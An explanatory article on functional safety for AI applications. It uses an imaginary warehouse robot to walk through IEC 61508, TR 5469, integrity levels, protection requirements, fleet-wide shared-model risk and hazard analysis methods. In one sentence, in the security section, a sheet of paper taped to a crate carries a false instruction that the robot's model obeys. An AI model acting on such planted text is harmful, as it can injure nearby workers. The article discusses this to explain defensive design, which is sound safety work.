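# Functional safety of AI applications: preventing harm from errors and accidents

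## What does functional safety mean for an AI application?

Functional safety is the part of the overall safety of a machine, vehicle or plant that depends on its control and protection systems working correctly. Such systems include the controller that fires a car's airbag, railway signalling, and the interlock that stops a press when someone opens the gate. The basic standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, from which many industries have derived their own versions. Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates functional safety because the established methods start from a written specification, while developers obtain much of an AI system's behaviour from data. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, brings the two fields together. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

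The example from here on is an imaginary warehouse robot with cameras, a microphone, and a wheeled base that carries an arm with a gripper. When a worker says "take the blue crate to packing table four", a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, turns the words and the camera picture into a list of steps: drive to the rack, grip the crate, lift it, drive to the table. An ordinary motion controller converts each step into motor commands. People on foot share the aisles with the robot. The base also carries a laser scanner with its own small controller, which together use no AI and cut the power to the wheels and arm when anything comes within a set distance.

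The vision-language model is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, explains how such models are trained. Older image classifiers needed pictures that people had labelled by hand, which limited the amount of training data. For a foundation model, the labels come from the data. The developer hides a word in a sentence, or the next frame of a video, and training adjusts the model until it predicts the missing piece well. The finished model takes the task as part of its input, so nobody has to train it separately for crates and for tables. It can also trigger actions, such as sending an e-mail or, in the robot, starting the arm. To do this, the model produces a call as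 text, and the surrounding software recognises the call, executes it and puts the result back into the model's input.

### The basic terms

TR 5469 takes its definitions from IEC 61508-4. Harm means physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. The robot's arm is a hazard even when nobody is near it. A hazardous event is one that may result in harm, such as the arm swinging across the aisle while a worker bends down to the lowest shelf. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The report also gives the broader definition that managers use, the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which would cover a late delivery, but does not apply it to functional safety.

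The equipment under control is the machinery itself, which in the robot means the wheels, arm and gripper. The robot's control system is separate and includes the vision-language model. A safety function puts or keeps the equipment in a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. For example, "stop the arm when a person comes within a metre of it" is a safety function, but "be careful around people" is not, because it names neither an event nor a state.

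TR 5469 uses the term "safe state" without defining it, but it defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A safe state is therefore a condition of the equipment in which the remaining risk is tolerable. For the robot this usually means standing still with the motors off, but not always. If the arm is holding a heavy crate above someone's shoulder, cutting the power may drop the crate, and if the gripper has closed on a hand, a robot that freezes keeps the hand trapped. Designers therefore have to choose the safe state separately for each hazardous event.

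### The order of risk reduction

Engineers repeatedly assess and reduce a machine's risks until the remaining risk is tolerable, meaning acceptable in the given context and by the current state of the art. IEC 61508 recognises an order of priority for this work. Inherently safe design comes first, such as motors too weak to injure anyone, a low top speed and routes that avoid the break area. Guards and protective devices, such as the robot's scanner, come second. Information for users, such as floor markings, training and the manual, comes last because it works only if people read it and act on it.

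Functional safety belongs to the middle step, guards and protective devices. The IEC definition covers electronics and "other risk reduction measures", which include non-technical measures under TR 5469's interpretation. The report does not cover AI used for inherently safe design or for user information. The order of priority matters in practice when building with AI. If the arm cannot press harder than a human body tolerates, the manufacturer has much less to prove about the scanner, and even less about the model.

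### Random failures and systematic failures

A worn-out relay contact is an example of a random hardware failure. Engineers cannot predict exactly when a relay will fail, but with enough relays in service they can measure how often it happens, and a common remedy is to fit a second relay. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedure or the documentation, and only a change there eliminates it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of two program threads that wrongly access the same variable at the same time. A second copy of the program does not help, because it contains the same flaw. Functional safety began with random hardware failures and turned towards systematic ones as software took over more safety functions.

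The errors of a trained model resemble systematic failures. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, explains that a model that no longer learns in use is a fixed mathematical function, so the same input always produces the same output, right or wrong. If the robot's model classifies a kneeling person in a grey jacket as a sack, it will repeat the error whenever that exact image recurs, and so will a fresh copy of the model on a new computer. Engineers call such a gap in performance a functional insufficiency, since nothing has worn out or broken.

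One can still speak of a failure probability, but it comes from the surroundings. Pai defines it as

Pr(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, Pr(x) is how often each input occurs, and 1_f(x) equals 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. If kneeling people in grey appear in one picture out of 100,000, they contribute exactly that much to the failure probability. Should the company then issue grey uniforms, the probability rises although the model has not changed at all.

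Repetition, a common protection against random failure, also loses much of its value. Pai describes a warning system for taxiing aircraft in which a neural network looks for No Entry signs in a sequence of 12 camera images. The system fails to confirm a sign if the network misses it in seven or more images. If the network misses one image in ten and the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives about a 5 in 100,000 chance of failing to confirm the sign. But successive images of the same sign in the same light are very similar, and Pai acknowledges that real images are not independent. In the extreme case, where the network misses either all 12 or none, the chance is one in ten. Pai uses the independent case only to set the requirement, and asks developers to verify the finished system with realistic, correlated data.

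Vision-language models do not fit this account perfectly. They commonly pick each word of their output partly by chance, so the same instruction and picture can lead to two different plans, and Khlaaf describes machine-learning models as non-deterministic. Their errors still differ from the failures of a worn relay, because the probability of a bad plan depends on the model's parameters and settings. It does not grow with age, and replacing the computer does not change it. Repair also differs from that of ordinary software, where a programmer can find and correct the faulty line. A trained model has no such line because its design determines, as Khlaaf points out, how it learns but not what it learns. Retraining may remove one error and introduce another.

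### Integrity levels

The more risk a safety function has to remove, the more dependable it must be. IEC 61508 grades this dependability in four safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding, and measures it differently depending on how often the function has to act. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, puts the boundary at one demand a year. Up to that rate, the measure is the average probability that the function fails dangerously when needed. Above it, the measure is the frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect people, whereas a scanner that stops the robot for no reason has failed safely.

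| Level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

At SIL 2, a function that rarely has to act may fail dangerously at most once in 100 demands. One that acts often may do so at most once in a million hours, or about 114 years of running day and night. The hourly limit applies to the robot's scanner because people cross the robot's path many times a shift. In a fleet of 1,000 robots at this limit, one scanner would fail dangerously about every six weeks. HSE, the British safety regulator, gives the lowest rate in the table, 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, as the lowest that anyone may claim for high-integrity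 systems that act often.

When demands on a safety function are rare, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* calculates the permitted probability of failure on demand by dividing the tolerable rate of the hazardous event by the rate of demands. Suppose the ordinary controller of a chemical tank lets it overfill once in ten years, and an overflow is tolerable once in 2,000 years. The emergency shut-off may then fail once in 200 demands, which is SIL 2. If the operator installs an AI controller that overfills the tank once a year, the same shut-off may fail only once in 2,000 demands, which is SIL 3. Both HSE and the IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, warn that a control system outside the safety function can increase the demands on it in this way.

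The figures in the table suit hardware, whose failure rates engineers can measure. For software, the standards prescribe more rigorous development methods at each higher level. A neural network fits neither approach well. Khlaaf found in 2023 that several techniques for building confidence in software, including static analysis and formal verification, did not carry over to machine-learning models. In aviation, Pai expects regulators to ask for both a level of rigour in development and a numerical target for the trained component.

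Machine builders use the performance levels of ISO 13849 (PL a to PL e) instead of SIL, and carmakers use the automotive safety integrity levels of ISO 26262 (ASIL A to ASIL D). In both scales, the last letter marks the most demanding level. The levels do not convert one for one because each standard has its own rules for reaching them.

### Three roles for AI

An AI component's role in relation to the safety function strongly affects what a manufacturer has to prove about it. TR 5469 distinguishes three roles and grades them further by usage level and technology class.

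- AI may work inside the safety function. This would apply to the robot if a neural network searched the camera images for people and triggered the stop. Every person the network missed would be a failure of the safety function itself.
- AI may control the equipment while a safety function without AI keeps the equipment safe. This is the robot as described. The model can produce a senseless plan and the scanner will still stop the wheels in front of a person. The arrangement is only as good as its coverage, however, and a scanner does nothing about a crate that slips from the gripper or a can of solvent that the arm sets down beside a heater.
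- AI may help to develop the safety function. An engineer might have a language model write code for the scanner's controller. No AI then runs in that controller, but an error in the code does.

The same machine can involve all three. The planned successor to the technical report, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, uses the same three-way division, according to the scope statement in *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the British standards body BSI.

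### Reliability, security and misuse

A reliable system consistently does what its specification requires. A robot that always reaches its destination by the shortest route at full speed is reliable, but it is also dangerous if that route crosses the break area. Conversely, a robot that halts without cause every ten minutes is unreliable but harms nobody. Khlaaf illustrates the difference with an automated car. The system requirement is that the car should take up the correct lane for the next turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

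Khlaaf uses the same distinction to criticize the habit in AI research of treating safety as alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human values and goals. On this view, meeting somebody's intention is one more requirement on the system, whereas safety concerns the harm a system can do even while it meets its specification. This is plainly right for the scanner, which has to work whether or not the plan matches the worker's order. A complete separation is less convincing for a robot that takes open-ended spoken orders, because a misinterpreted order is itself a cause of hazardous events. Any work that makes misinterpretation rarer also reduces the demands on the scanner.

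Safety means keeping a system from harming its surroundings, while security means protecting the system from outside harm, often by an adversary. An attack can also make a system unsafe, for example when somebody tapes a sheet of paper with a false instruction to a crate and the model treats the text as an order. Mock and colleagues count such manipulated inputs among the attacks on foundation models. The scanner stops the robot whether the bad plan comes from an error or from the sheet of paper, but an attacker who can change the scanner's settings can remove the protection against both. A second BSI notice on the TS 22440 series includes the effect of security threats on safety in its scope.

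Protection against misuse concerns people who use a working system to cause harm, for example by making deepfakes or malicious code. Functional safety covers part of this, because the risk assessment has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. This includes a worker riding on the robot's base to avoid walking. Access control and criminal law deal with deliberate harm, such as steering the robot into a colleague on purpose.

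### Software agents without an actuator

Many AI agents act only through software, by reading files, writing code and calling other programs. Whether functional safety applies to them depends on the definition of the term.

The IEC defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, and leaves open how it comes about. An agent that changes the temperature setting of a chemical reactor over the plant's network falls under functional safety even though it has no actuators of its own, because the reactor is the equipment under control and the agent is part of its control system. Systems that only give advice can fall under it too. The IET guide's examples include certain decision-support systems, such as those for clinical decisions and for managing an ambulance service. These examples don't quite fit the guide's focus on automated systems that perform "executive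 actions", since a doctor or a dispatcher acts on the advice. Including them still seems sensible, because a dispatcher with forty open calls will mostly follow the ranking on the screen.

It is less clear whether functional safety covers the loss of data or money. TR 5469 notes that safety functions also reduce the risk of serious economic consequences, but it describes the discipline as concerned with people and the environment and only "in some cases" with damage to products or equipment. An agent that deletes a company's customer records causes a loss without injuring anyone, and the definitions do not settle whether those records count as property.

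Mock and colleagues define functional safety more broadly, as addressing risks in which errors or accidents in an AI application result in "a threat to the outside world". The deleted records would count under this definition, which doesn't require equipment or injury to be involved. Khlaaf goes further and lists a language model whose output is biased against some groups as a hazard, assigning it a severity and a likelihood as an engineer would for a machine.

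The wide reading has some merit, since the same agent may draft letters today and adjust pumps next month. But the tools of functional safety need a specific hazardous event and a safe state. The reactor is in a safe state when the heating is off. For an agent about to delete a file or make a payment, holding the action until a person approves it can serve as the safe state. Biased text has no comparable state for a protective device to restore, and it is hard to say what a SIL for it would measure. The IEC definition of harm is therefore the more workable boundary. A software agent falls within it if one can trace a path from its output to injury or to damage to property or the environment, even through another computer or a person who relied on the output.

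## Why do more powerful foundation models raise the protection needed?

Mock and colleagues claim that powerful foundation models lead to the use of AI for more complex and responsible tasks, which often increases the need for functional safety protection. On this view, an application built on a better model often needs more protection, even though the model should make fewer mistakes. They state the claim in one sentence without setting out the premises, but we can reconstruct them.

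One premise is that more capable systems are used for more tasks. A robot that follows a painted line can carry crates between two fixed points and do little else. Once a robot can follow the instruction "fetch the drum from the solvent store and hold it while I open it", someone will eventually give it that instruction. Mock and colleagues add that developers can build services on foundation models so quickly and easily that they do not always carry out proper quality assurance, which makes errors more likely.

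The next premise is that wider use raises the severity of the possible harm, the number of people exposed to it, or the share of errors that nobody checks. A robot moving a drum of solvent can do more damage than one moving a crate of towels. A robot that serves every aisle works near more people than one on a fixed line, and if it carries out forty steps from a single order, workers have fewer chances to check its next step.

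The last premise, that the protection needed depends on these quantities, follows almost directly from the definition of risk. Whether people extend the use, and whether doing so is dangerous, varies from case to case. For example, a company may put a newer model into an existing robot and change nothing else. The word "often" in the claim allows for such cases.

### The protection requirements analysis

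Fraunhofer IAIS had already published a procedure for judging how much protection an application needs, the AI Assessment Catalog, in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023). An assessor considers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each, the assessor asks how much damage a malfunction could do and sets the protection requirement at low, medium or high. The levels for safety and security are as follows.

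| Protection requirement | Condition | Example in the catalog |
|---|---|---|
| High | A malfunction can injure people or cause very high financial damage | Detecting people and objects in an autonomous vehicle |
| Medium | A malfunction cannot directly injure people but can cause high financial damage | Transporting goods in storage |
| Low | A malfunction causes medium financial damage at worst | Composing music |

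The medium-level example, in which damage comes from unloading goods in the wrong place or at the wrong height, is close to the warehouse robot. But the robot belongs at the high level because people on foot share its aisles. In a fenced hall where nobody walks, the same robot with the same model could be at the medium level. A software agent that deletes a company's records could reach the high level through financial damage alone.

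At this stage, the assessor does not consider how likely the malfunction is, so a more accurate model cannot lower the protection requirement, but a new task can raise it. The assessor can usually leave out a dimension with a low requirement. Reliability, however, always rates at least medium, because an application whose errors had no consequences could just as well produce random output.

At the medium and high levels, the developer carries out a risk analysis. For functional safety, this means working out which malfunctions could cause injury or damage and how probable they are, taking into account foreseeable misuse and unexpected starts of the machine. The developer also decides which errors the embedding (the ordinary software and hardware around the AI component) has to intercept. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a device whose cameras do not recognise glass as an obstacle,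 but whose pressure sensors can stop it when it meets resistance.

The developer then turns the objectives into criteria that others can check. These must cover the type and severity of possible injuries, the number of people affected, the costs and the probability of occurrence, with a target value for each. The catalog contains no general thresholds, because a figure that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. The developer therefore has to argue that the chosen values are acceptable. The lack of fixed thresholds makes the procedure widely applicable, but two competent assessors could accept different risks for the same robot.

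The next step covers the measures, which may concern the data, the AI component, the embedding or the operation of the finished application. For the warehouse robot, they might include test pictures of crouching workers, a check of each planned step against a list of permitted actions, and a monthly review of near misses. The developer documents each measure and, depending on its type, adds test results or a description of the process. The overall assessment compares all this evidence with the criteria and records any gaps. A gap does not automatically mean failure, because the assessor weighs the remaining risk against the protection requirement. Finally, the assessor considers the six dimensions together, since improving one can make another worse.

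The catalog has limits that matter for such a robot. It normally assumes a single AI component and does not cover interactions between several, such as a speech recogniser that passes a misheard order to the planning model. It also restricts functional safety to malfunctions, which excludes the case where the robot detects a person correctly but cannot brake in time because its load is too heavy. Finally, its three-level scale is coarse. The requirement is already high once people can be injured, so any further increase in danger shows up only in the risk analysis.

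### What happens when the review disappears

A simple calculation shows how a better model can lead to more harm. All the numbers in it are invented. The harm rate per hour is

H = n · p · u · h

where n is the number of tasks per hour, p the probability of an error in a task, u the share of errors that nobody catches, and h the chance that an uncaught error harms someone. Dividing H by the tolerable harm rate gives the factor by which protective measures must reduce the risk.

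Suppose the robot performs 10 tasks an hour and its model makes a mistake in one task out of 100. A worker reads every plan before the robot starts and catches 99 out of 100 mistakes. One in 100 uncaught mistakes injures somebody. The harm rate is then 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per hour, or one injury in 100,000 hours. If the tolerable rate is 0.0000001 per hour, the scanner and other measures have to reduce the risk by a factor of 100.

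The manufacturer now installs a model that is ten times more accurate. The table shows the result for three ways of using it.

| Use | Error probability | Share uncaught | Harm rate per hour | Risk reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, careful review | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 100 |
| New model, careful review | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 10 |
| New model, review misses one error in ten | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 100 |
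| New model, no review | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1,000 |

The better model makes the robot safer and cuts the need for protection to a tenth if the review stays as careful as before, but without the review the need rises to ten times the original figure. For a protective function that rarely has to act, this tenfold increase is the difference between SIL 1 and SIL 2. To be as safe without the review as the old model was with it, the new model could make only one mistake in 10,000 tasks, a hundredfold improvement on the old one. In general, to keep the risk the same, the error probability has to fall by the same factor as the share of uncaught errors rises.

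A more accurate model gives the company a reason to drop the review. With the old model, the worker with the tablet finds a mistake about every 10 hours. With the new one, a mistake comes up about every 100 hours, and paying someone to read ten plans an hour looks like a waste of wages. Mock and colleagues also warn of blind trust, which language models can encourage because their output sounds human and often self-assured. Even if the company keeps the review, a less attentive worker can cancel out the whole gain in accuracy, as the third row of the table shows. The figure of 99 mistakes caught out of 100 is certainly generous.

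Users of software agents already review less as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the AI company Anthropic found that new users of its programming agent Claude Code let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users give it more autonomy. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual, although The Decoder describes the increase as modest. These users still supervise the agent, but they now stop it midway instead of approving its actions beforehand. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but a worker who sees a robot's arm swing the wrong way may have only half a second to react.

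The formula leaves out several things. It treats all injuries as equal, but giving the robot more responsibility may turn a possible bruise into a possible death. Society tolerates deaths at a much lower rate than bruises, so the protection needed rises even if H does not change. The formula also treats the share of uncaught errors and the chance of harm as independent, which is optimistic because the mistakes a worker overlooks on a tablet may well be the ones that people in the aisle fail to see coming. And a robot that no longer waits for approval will probably complete more than 10 tasks an hour.

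### Does the requirement belong to the model or to the application?

Mock and colleagues argue that protection requirements follow from the purpose of an application and not from the technology inside it, which comes close to saying that only applications need protection, not models. They compare two systems that recognise people in camera pictures. One turns on the light at the front door of a private house for people but not for dogs and cats. The other is part of safe.TrAIn, a German project for driverless regional trains. If the system at the house overlooks a person, a visitor is left in the dark, but the same error on a train may lead to a death.

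More powerful models raise the need for protection because of what people do with them. If a warehouse replaces a robot's model but keeps its tasks, loads and supervision the same, the damage an error could do stays the same. The need for protection rises when the manager sends the robot to the solvent store because the new model can read the labels there. Stein (2026) makes a similar distinction for software agents in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. The underlying model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, but its tools determine whether this can cause damage.

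Foundation models make it harder to define the limits of an application. A conventional machine has a fixed set of functions, and it takes an engineer to add another. But if a warehouse robot takes its tasks from spoken orders, a worker can give it a new function in one sentence, without anybody repeating the risk analysis. The manufacturer therefore has to decide which orders the robot may carry out and enforce that decision with ordinary software.

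### Why nobody can assess a foundation model for every use

Mock and colleagues give three reasons why testing a foundation model once and reusing the result for every application does not work. The most basic is that a safety assessment of an AI application is a structured collection of individual results, not a mathematical proof, and together those results have to be sufficient for a stated task and environment. A foundation model can perform an open-ended number of tasks in an unlimited number of environments, so no collection of results would be sufficient.

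The dimensions also conflict with each other, and only the application's purpose can settle which should take priority. A warehouse might accept a slower robot to get fewer errors, while a chatbot provider might accept more errors to get faster responses. Without knowing the purpose, nobody can judge how much harm an error would do either, as the examples of the front-door light and the train show.

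Defining the task takes work even for a single application. If a system has to recognise people near a vehicle, the developer must decide whether this includes someone with only one hand visible at the edge of the picture, or someone standing more than a hundred metres away. The developer also has to describe the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. For road vehicles, formal languages and standards exist for this. Mock and colleagues consider it practically impossible to give an equivalent description of everything that might be put into a foundation model. Their example for a language model has a far smaller domain, containing only texts that describe how often somebody turned a coin over, with at most two turns. The model has to say whether the coin then shows heads or tails.

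Developers compare foundation models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Benchmarks help them choose a model, but a good result does not carry over to a specialised task. A model that summarises news articles well may fail with legal texts, where a human reader needs specialist knowledge to recognise what is important. A bad result is more informative. If a model often overlooks kneeling people in general test pictures, there is little reason to expect it to do better in a warehouse. Developers can therefore use these tests to reject a model for a safety-relevant use, but not to approve it.

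### When the AI replaces a more dangerous human

The calculation above compares one robot with another, but many companies will compare the robot with a person. Suppose forklift drivers in a warehouse injure somebody once in 100,000 hours and the robot, with all its protective measures, does so once in a million hours. Replacing the drivers would prevent nine out of ten injuries, but the robot's injury rate would still be ten times the tolerable rate of one in ten million hours.

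The comparison with the drivers is a good argument for introducing the robot, but it does not show that the robot has enough protection, because a further improvement may be cheap. If a slightly lower top speed would remove most of the remaining injuries, the fact that forklifts are worse is a weak reason to leave it out. The objection is stronger when the last tenfold reduction in risk is so expensive that the company keeps its forklifts, because a strict requirement then leads to more injuries than a lenient one. The definition of tolerable risk gives an assessor some room to take this into account.

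Such a comparison needs injury rates for people and machines doing the same work, which are hard to obtain even for cars. The comparison is impossible for tasks that nobody did before the robot arrived, and Mock and colleagues claim that these tasks are part of the problem. Replacing many people with copies of one model also changes how accidents are distributed.

### One model in many applications

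Robots that run the same model share its faults, whereas forklift drivers each have their own bad habits. Stein points out that many agents run on the same few language models, so a fault in a widely used model spreads to every agent built on it. A single bad update could cause failures in many places at once, including in financial systems or critical infrastructure. Stein describes such structural risks as mostly theoretical so far.

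Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in a given year, so the fleet averages one accident a year. If the accidents are independent, more than a third of all years pass without any, and a year with ten or more practically never occurs. At the opposite extreme, where one error in the shared model causes every robot to have an accident in the same year, there are no accidents in 999 years out of 1,000 and 1,000 accidents in the remaining one. The average is the same, but hospitals, insurers and manufacturers would have to plan for the two cases differently.

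Assessing each application separately does not reveal this difference. Each warehouse owner finds the same small probability and may be right to accept it, but nobody assesses the warehouses together. Stein reports that some regulators already monitor how far critical organisations depend on a few large language models, and suggests that regulators also monitor which tools the agents in these organisations can use. Sharing a model also has the advantage that one correction can reach every robot, but the manufacturer then has to check the corrected model in each application because retraining can introduce new errors.

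### Are AI systems getting more responsible tasks?

The premise that more capable models are used more widely needs evidence, and most of the available figures concern software. The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is likely to complete half the time. METR calculates it from more than a hundred software tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts it at about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

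METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

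These figures are uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too few to establish its upper limit. Lee also notes that the tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike much real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin doubts that the measure shows anything of substance. He notes that the horizons are much shorter when the required success rate is 80 percent, and that mistakes have consequences in very few of the tasks.

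The most serious weakness for functional safety is that mistakes are not penalized. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can run the program, read the error message and try again, but a robot cannot undo dropping a crate. A success rate of 50 percent is also far below what even SIL 1 requires. The time horizon therefore does not measure safety. It indicates which tasks people may be tempted to delegate, and longer tasks have fewer natural points at which somebody checks the result.

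Stein's study looks more closely at what people actually delegate. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026, and used download figures to estimate how widely agents used them. Some tools only read data or help with analysis, while action tools change something, for example by editing a file, sending an e-mail or steering a drone. Action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of total use in 16 months. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a computer or a browser, and the range of actions these allow has no clear limit.

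Most of this activity still has no close link to physical harm. Software development accounts for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of the downloads. Stein rated the stakes of each tool by the occupations it supports and found that most action tools serve medium-stakes work such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions are a fast-growing exception. The data cover only public tools, and agents may never have used some of the tools that were downloaded. The data support the view that AI systems are acting more and advising less, but they are only weak evidence that this is happening where people can get hurt.

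None of these figures covers robots. In robotics, the development to watch is the vision-language-action model. Like the warehouse robot's model, it takes in pictures and instructions, but it produces movements instead of a list of steps. Ordinary software therefore has less opportunity to check a step before the arm carries it out. For these models, the time horizon is also a poor guide to possible harm, because a two-second movement can injure somebody as badly as a plan that takes all day.

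## How are the hazards of an AI application found and rated?

The three levels of the AI Assessment Catalog show that the warehouse robot needs a lot of protection, but they don't determine how dependable its scanner has to be. To find that out, engineers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment, which carmakers abbreviate to HARA. They describe the machine and its limits, list its possible malfunctions, and combine each with the situations in which it could occur. They then rate the resulting hazardous events and set a safety goal and an integrity level for each event that people need protection from.

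Manufacturers of industrial robots find and rate hazards using the general machine safety standard ISO 12100. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2011 edition of the robot standard ISO 10218-1 added six paragraphs of guidance and a list of significant hazards that served as direct input to the assessment. The 2025 edition only requires an assessment according to ISO 12100 and mentions the list in a note, so manufacturers have to do more of the work of identifying hazards themselves.

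### The limits of the robot

IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of the German accident insurers, distinguishes limits of space, time and use in its guide to ISO 13849. For the warehouse robot, the limits of space are the aisles and the packing tables. The limit of time might be ten years, during which brake wear lengthens the stopping distance. The limits of use might be that the robot carries crates of up to 15 kilograms at walking pace among trained staff, although delivery drivers also come in. The limits of use also cover foreseeable misuse, such as a worker taping over the scanner because it stops the robot too often. The assessor also considers setup, troubleshooting, cleaning and maintenance, and first assesses the machine as if it had no protective measures.

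### Finding the malfunctions

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts apply guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse", "other than" and "late" to each intended function. For the function "lift the crate to one metre", "more" could mean that the arm lifts the crate to two metres and breaks a sprinkler, "reverse" that it lowers the crate onto a foot, and "late" that it starts to lift after a worker has reached in to straighten the label. A late lift is realistic for a robot with a large model. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) names slow inference as a safety problem, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robots, lists outdated estimates of the surroundings among the operational hazards. If the model needs two seconds to plan, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second will be three metres from their position in the image it used.

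HAZOP suits trained networks quite well because its guide words describe wrong outputs regardless of their cause. It tends to miss plans in which every step is correct but the result is dangerous, such as when a robot stacks crates in front of a fire door.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* (2025) describes it as evaluating possible failures, their causes and effects, and the existing controls that prevent or detect them. Suppose the pressure sensor in the gripper sticks at "firm grip". The controller stops tightening, the crate slips, and no existing control detects this. The engineer might then add a scale in the wrist that detects changes in weight.

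For a neural network, the engineer can still list failure modes, such as overlooking a person or placing them a metre too far to the left, and can trace the effects. The difficulty lies in the causes. Nothing has broken, and no data sheet gives a failure rate as it would for a relay. TR 5469, in the edition of the Bureau of Indian Standards, therefore also suggests a process FMEA, which examines the steps of training for sources of bias and limitation. It gives no worked example, but one for the robot might look like this:

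| Training step | What can go wrong | Effect on the robot | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting pictures | All pictures come from the day shift | Overlooks people in dim light | Compare the lighting with that on the night shift |
| Labelling | Labellers mark kneeling people as goods | Treats kneeling people as obstacles to push aside | Second labeller for all pictures of people |
| Splitting the data | Same person in training and test pictures | Test results look too good | Split by person and by day |

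This finds mistakes the developer can correct before the robot exists, but it can't show that the finished network has learned the right thing from good data. It also covers only the steps the manufacturer can inspect. If the manufacturer buys a foundation model and retrains it on 5,000 warehouse pictures, most of the training happened at another company.

Fault tree analysis starts from one unwanted event and works down to its causes. The engineer joins causes with AND if all of them have to occur and with OR if one is enough. At the top of the example tree, the arm hits a person if the model commands a movement towards somebody AND the scanner fails to stop it. One level down, the scanner fails to stop the movement if a sensor is blind, a controller is frozen OR a relay's contacts are welded.

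Suppose the model commands such a movement once in 1,000 hours and the scanner fails once in 1,000 demands. If the two are independent, the arm hits somebody once in a million hours. But perhaps one in 100 of the dangerous commands occurs because steam from a cleaning machine hides a worker from the cameras, and the same steam blinds the scanner. The arm then hits somebody about 11 times in a million hours.

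A fault tree is good at exposing such shared causes if somebody thinks to include the steam. The model's failure probability is the weak part of the analysis because it changes with the surroundings. A fault tree also covers only the events that somebody has put at the top.

### The ISO 13849 risk graph

A malfunction becomes a hazardous event only in certain situations. A robot arm that jerks sideways harms no one in an empty aisle but may fracture the skull of a worker bending down beside it. The number of combinations of malfunction and situation grows quickly. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,000 cases from car projects that all concern a single malfunction, unintended drive torque, and differ in factors such as manoeuvre, weather, speed and who is nearby.

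For machinery, the risk graph in ISO 13849-1 determines the required performance level from three ratings. Severity is S1 for injuries that normally heal and S2 for irreversible injury or death. Frequency is F1 if people are exposed seldom or briefly and F2 if they are exposed often or for long. Avoidance is P1 if a person can escape under certain conditions and P2 if escape is hardly possible.

| Severity | Frequency | P1 | P2 |
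|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | F1 | PL a | PL b |
| S1 | F2 | PL b | PL c |
| S2 | F1 | PL c | PL d |
| S2 | F2 | PL d | PL e |

The required level starts at PL a. F2 and P2 each raise it by one level, and S2 raises it by two. If the manufacturer weakens the arm enough that a blow can only bruise, the required level therefore falls by two.

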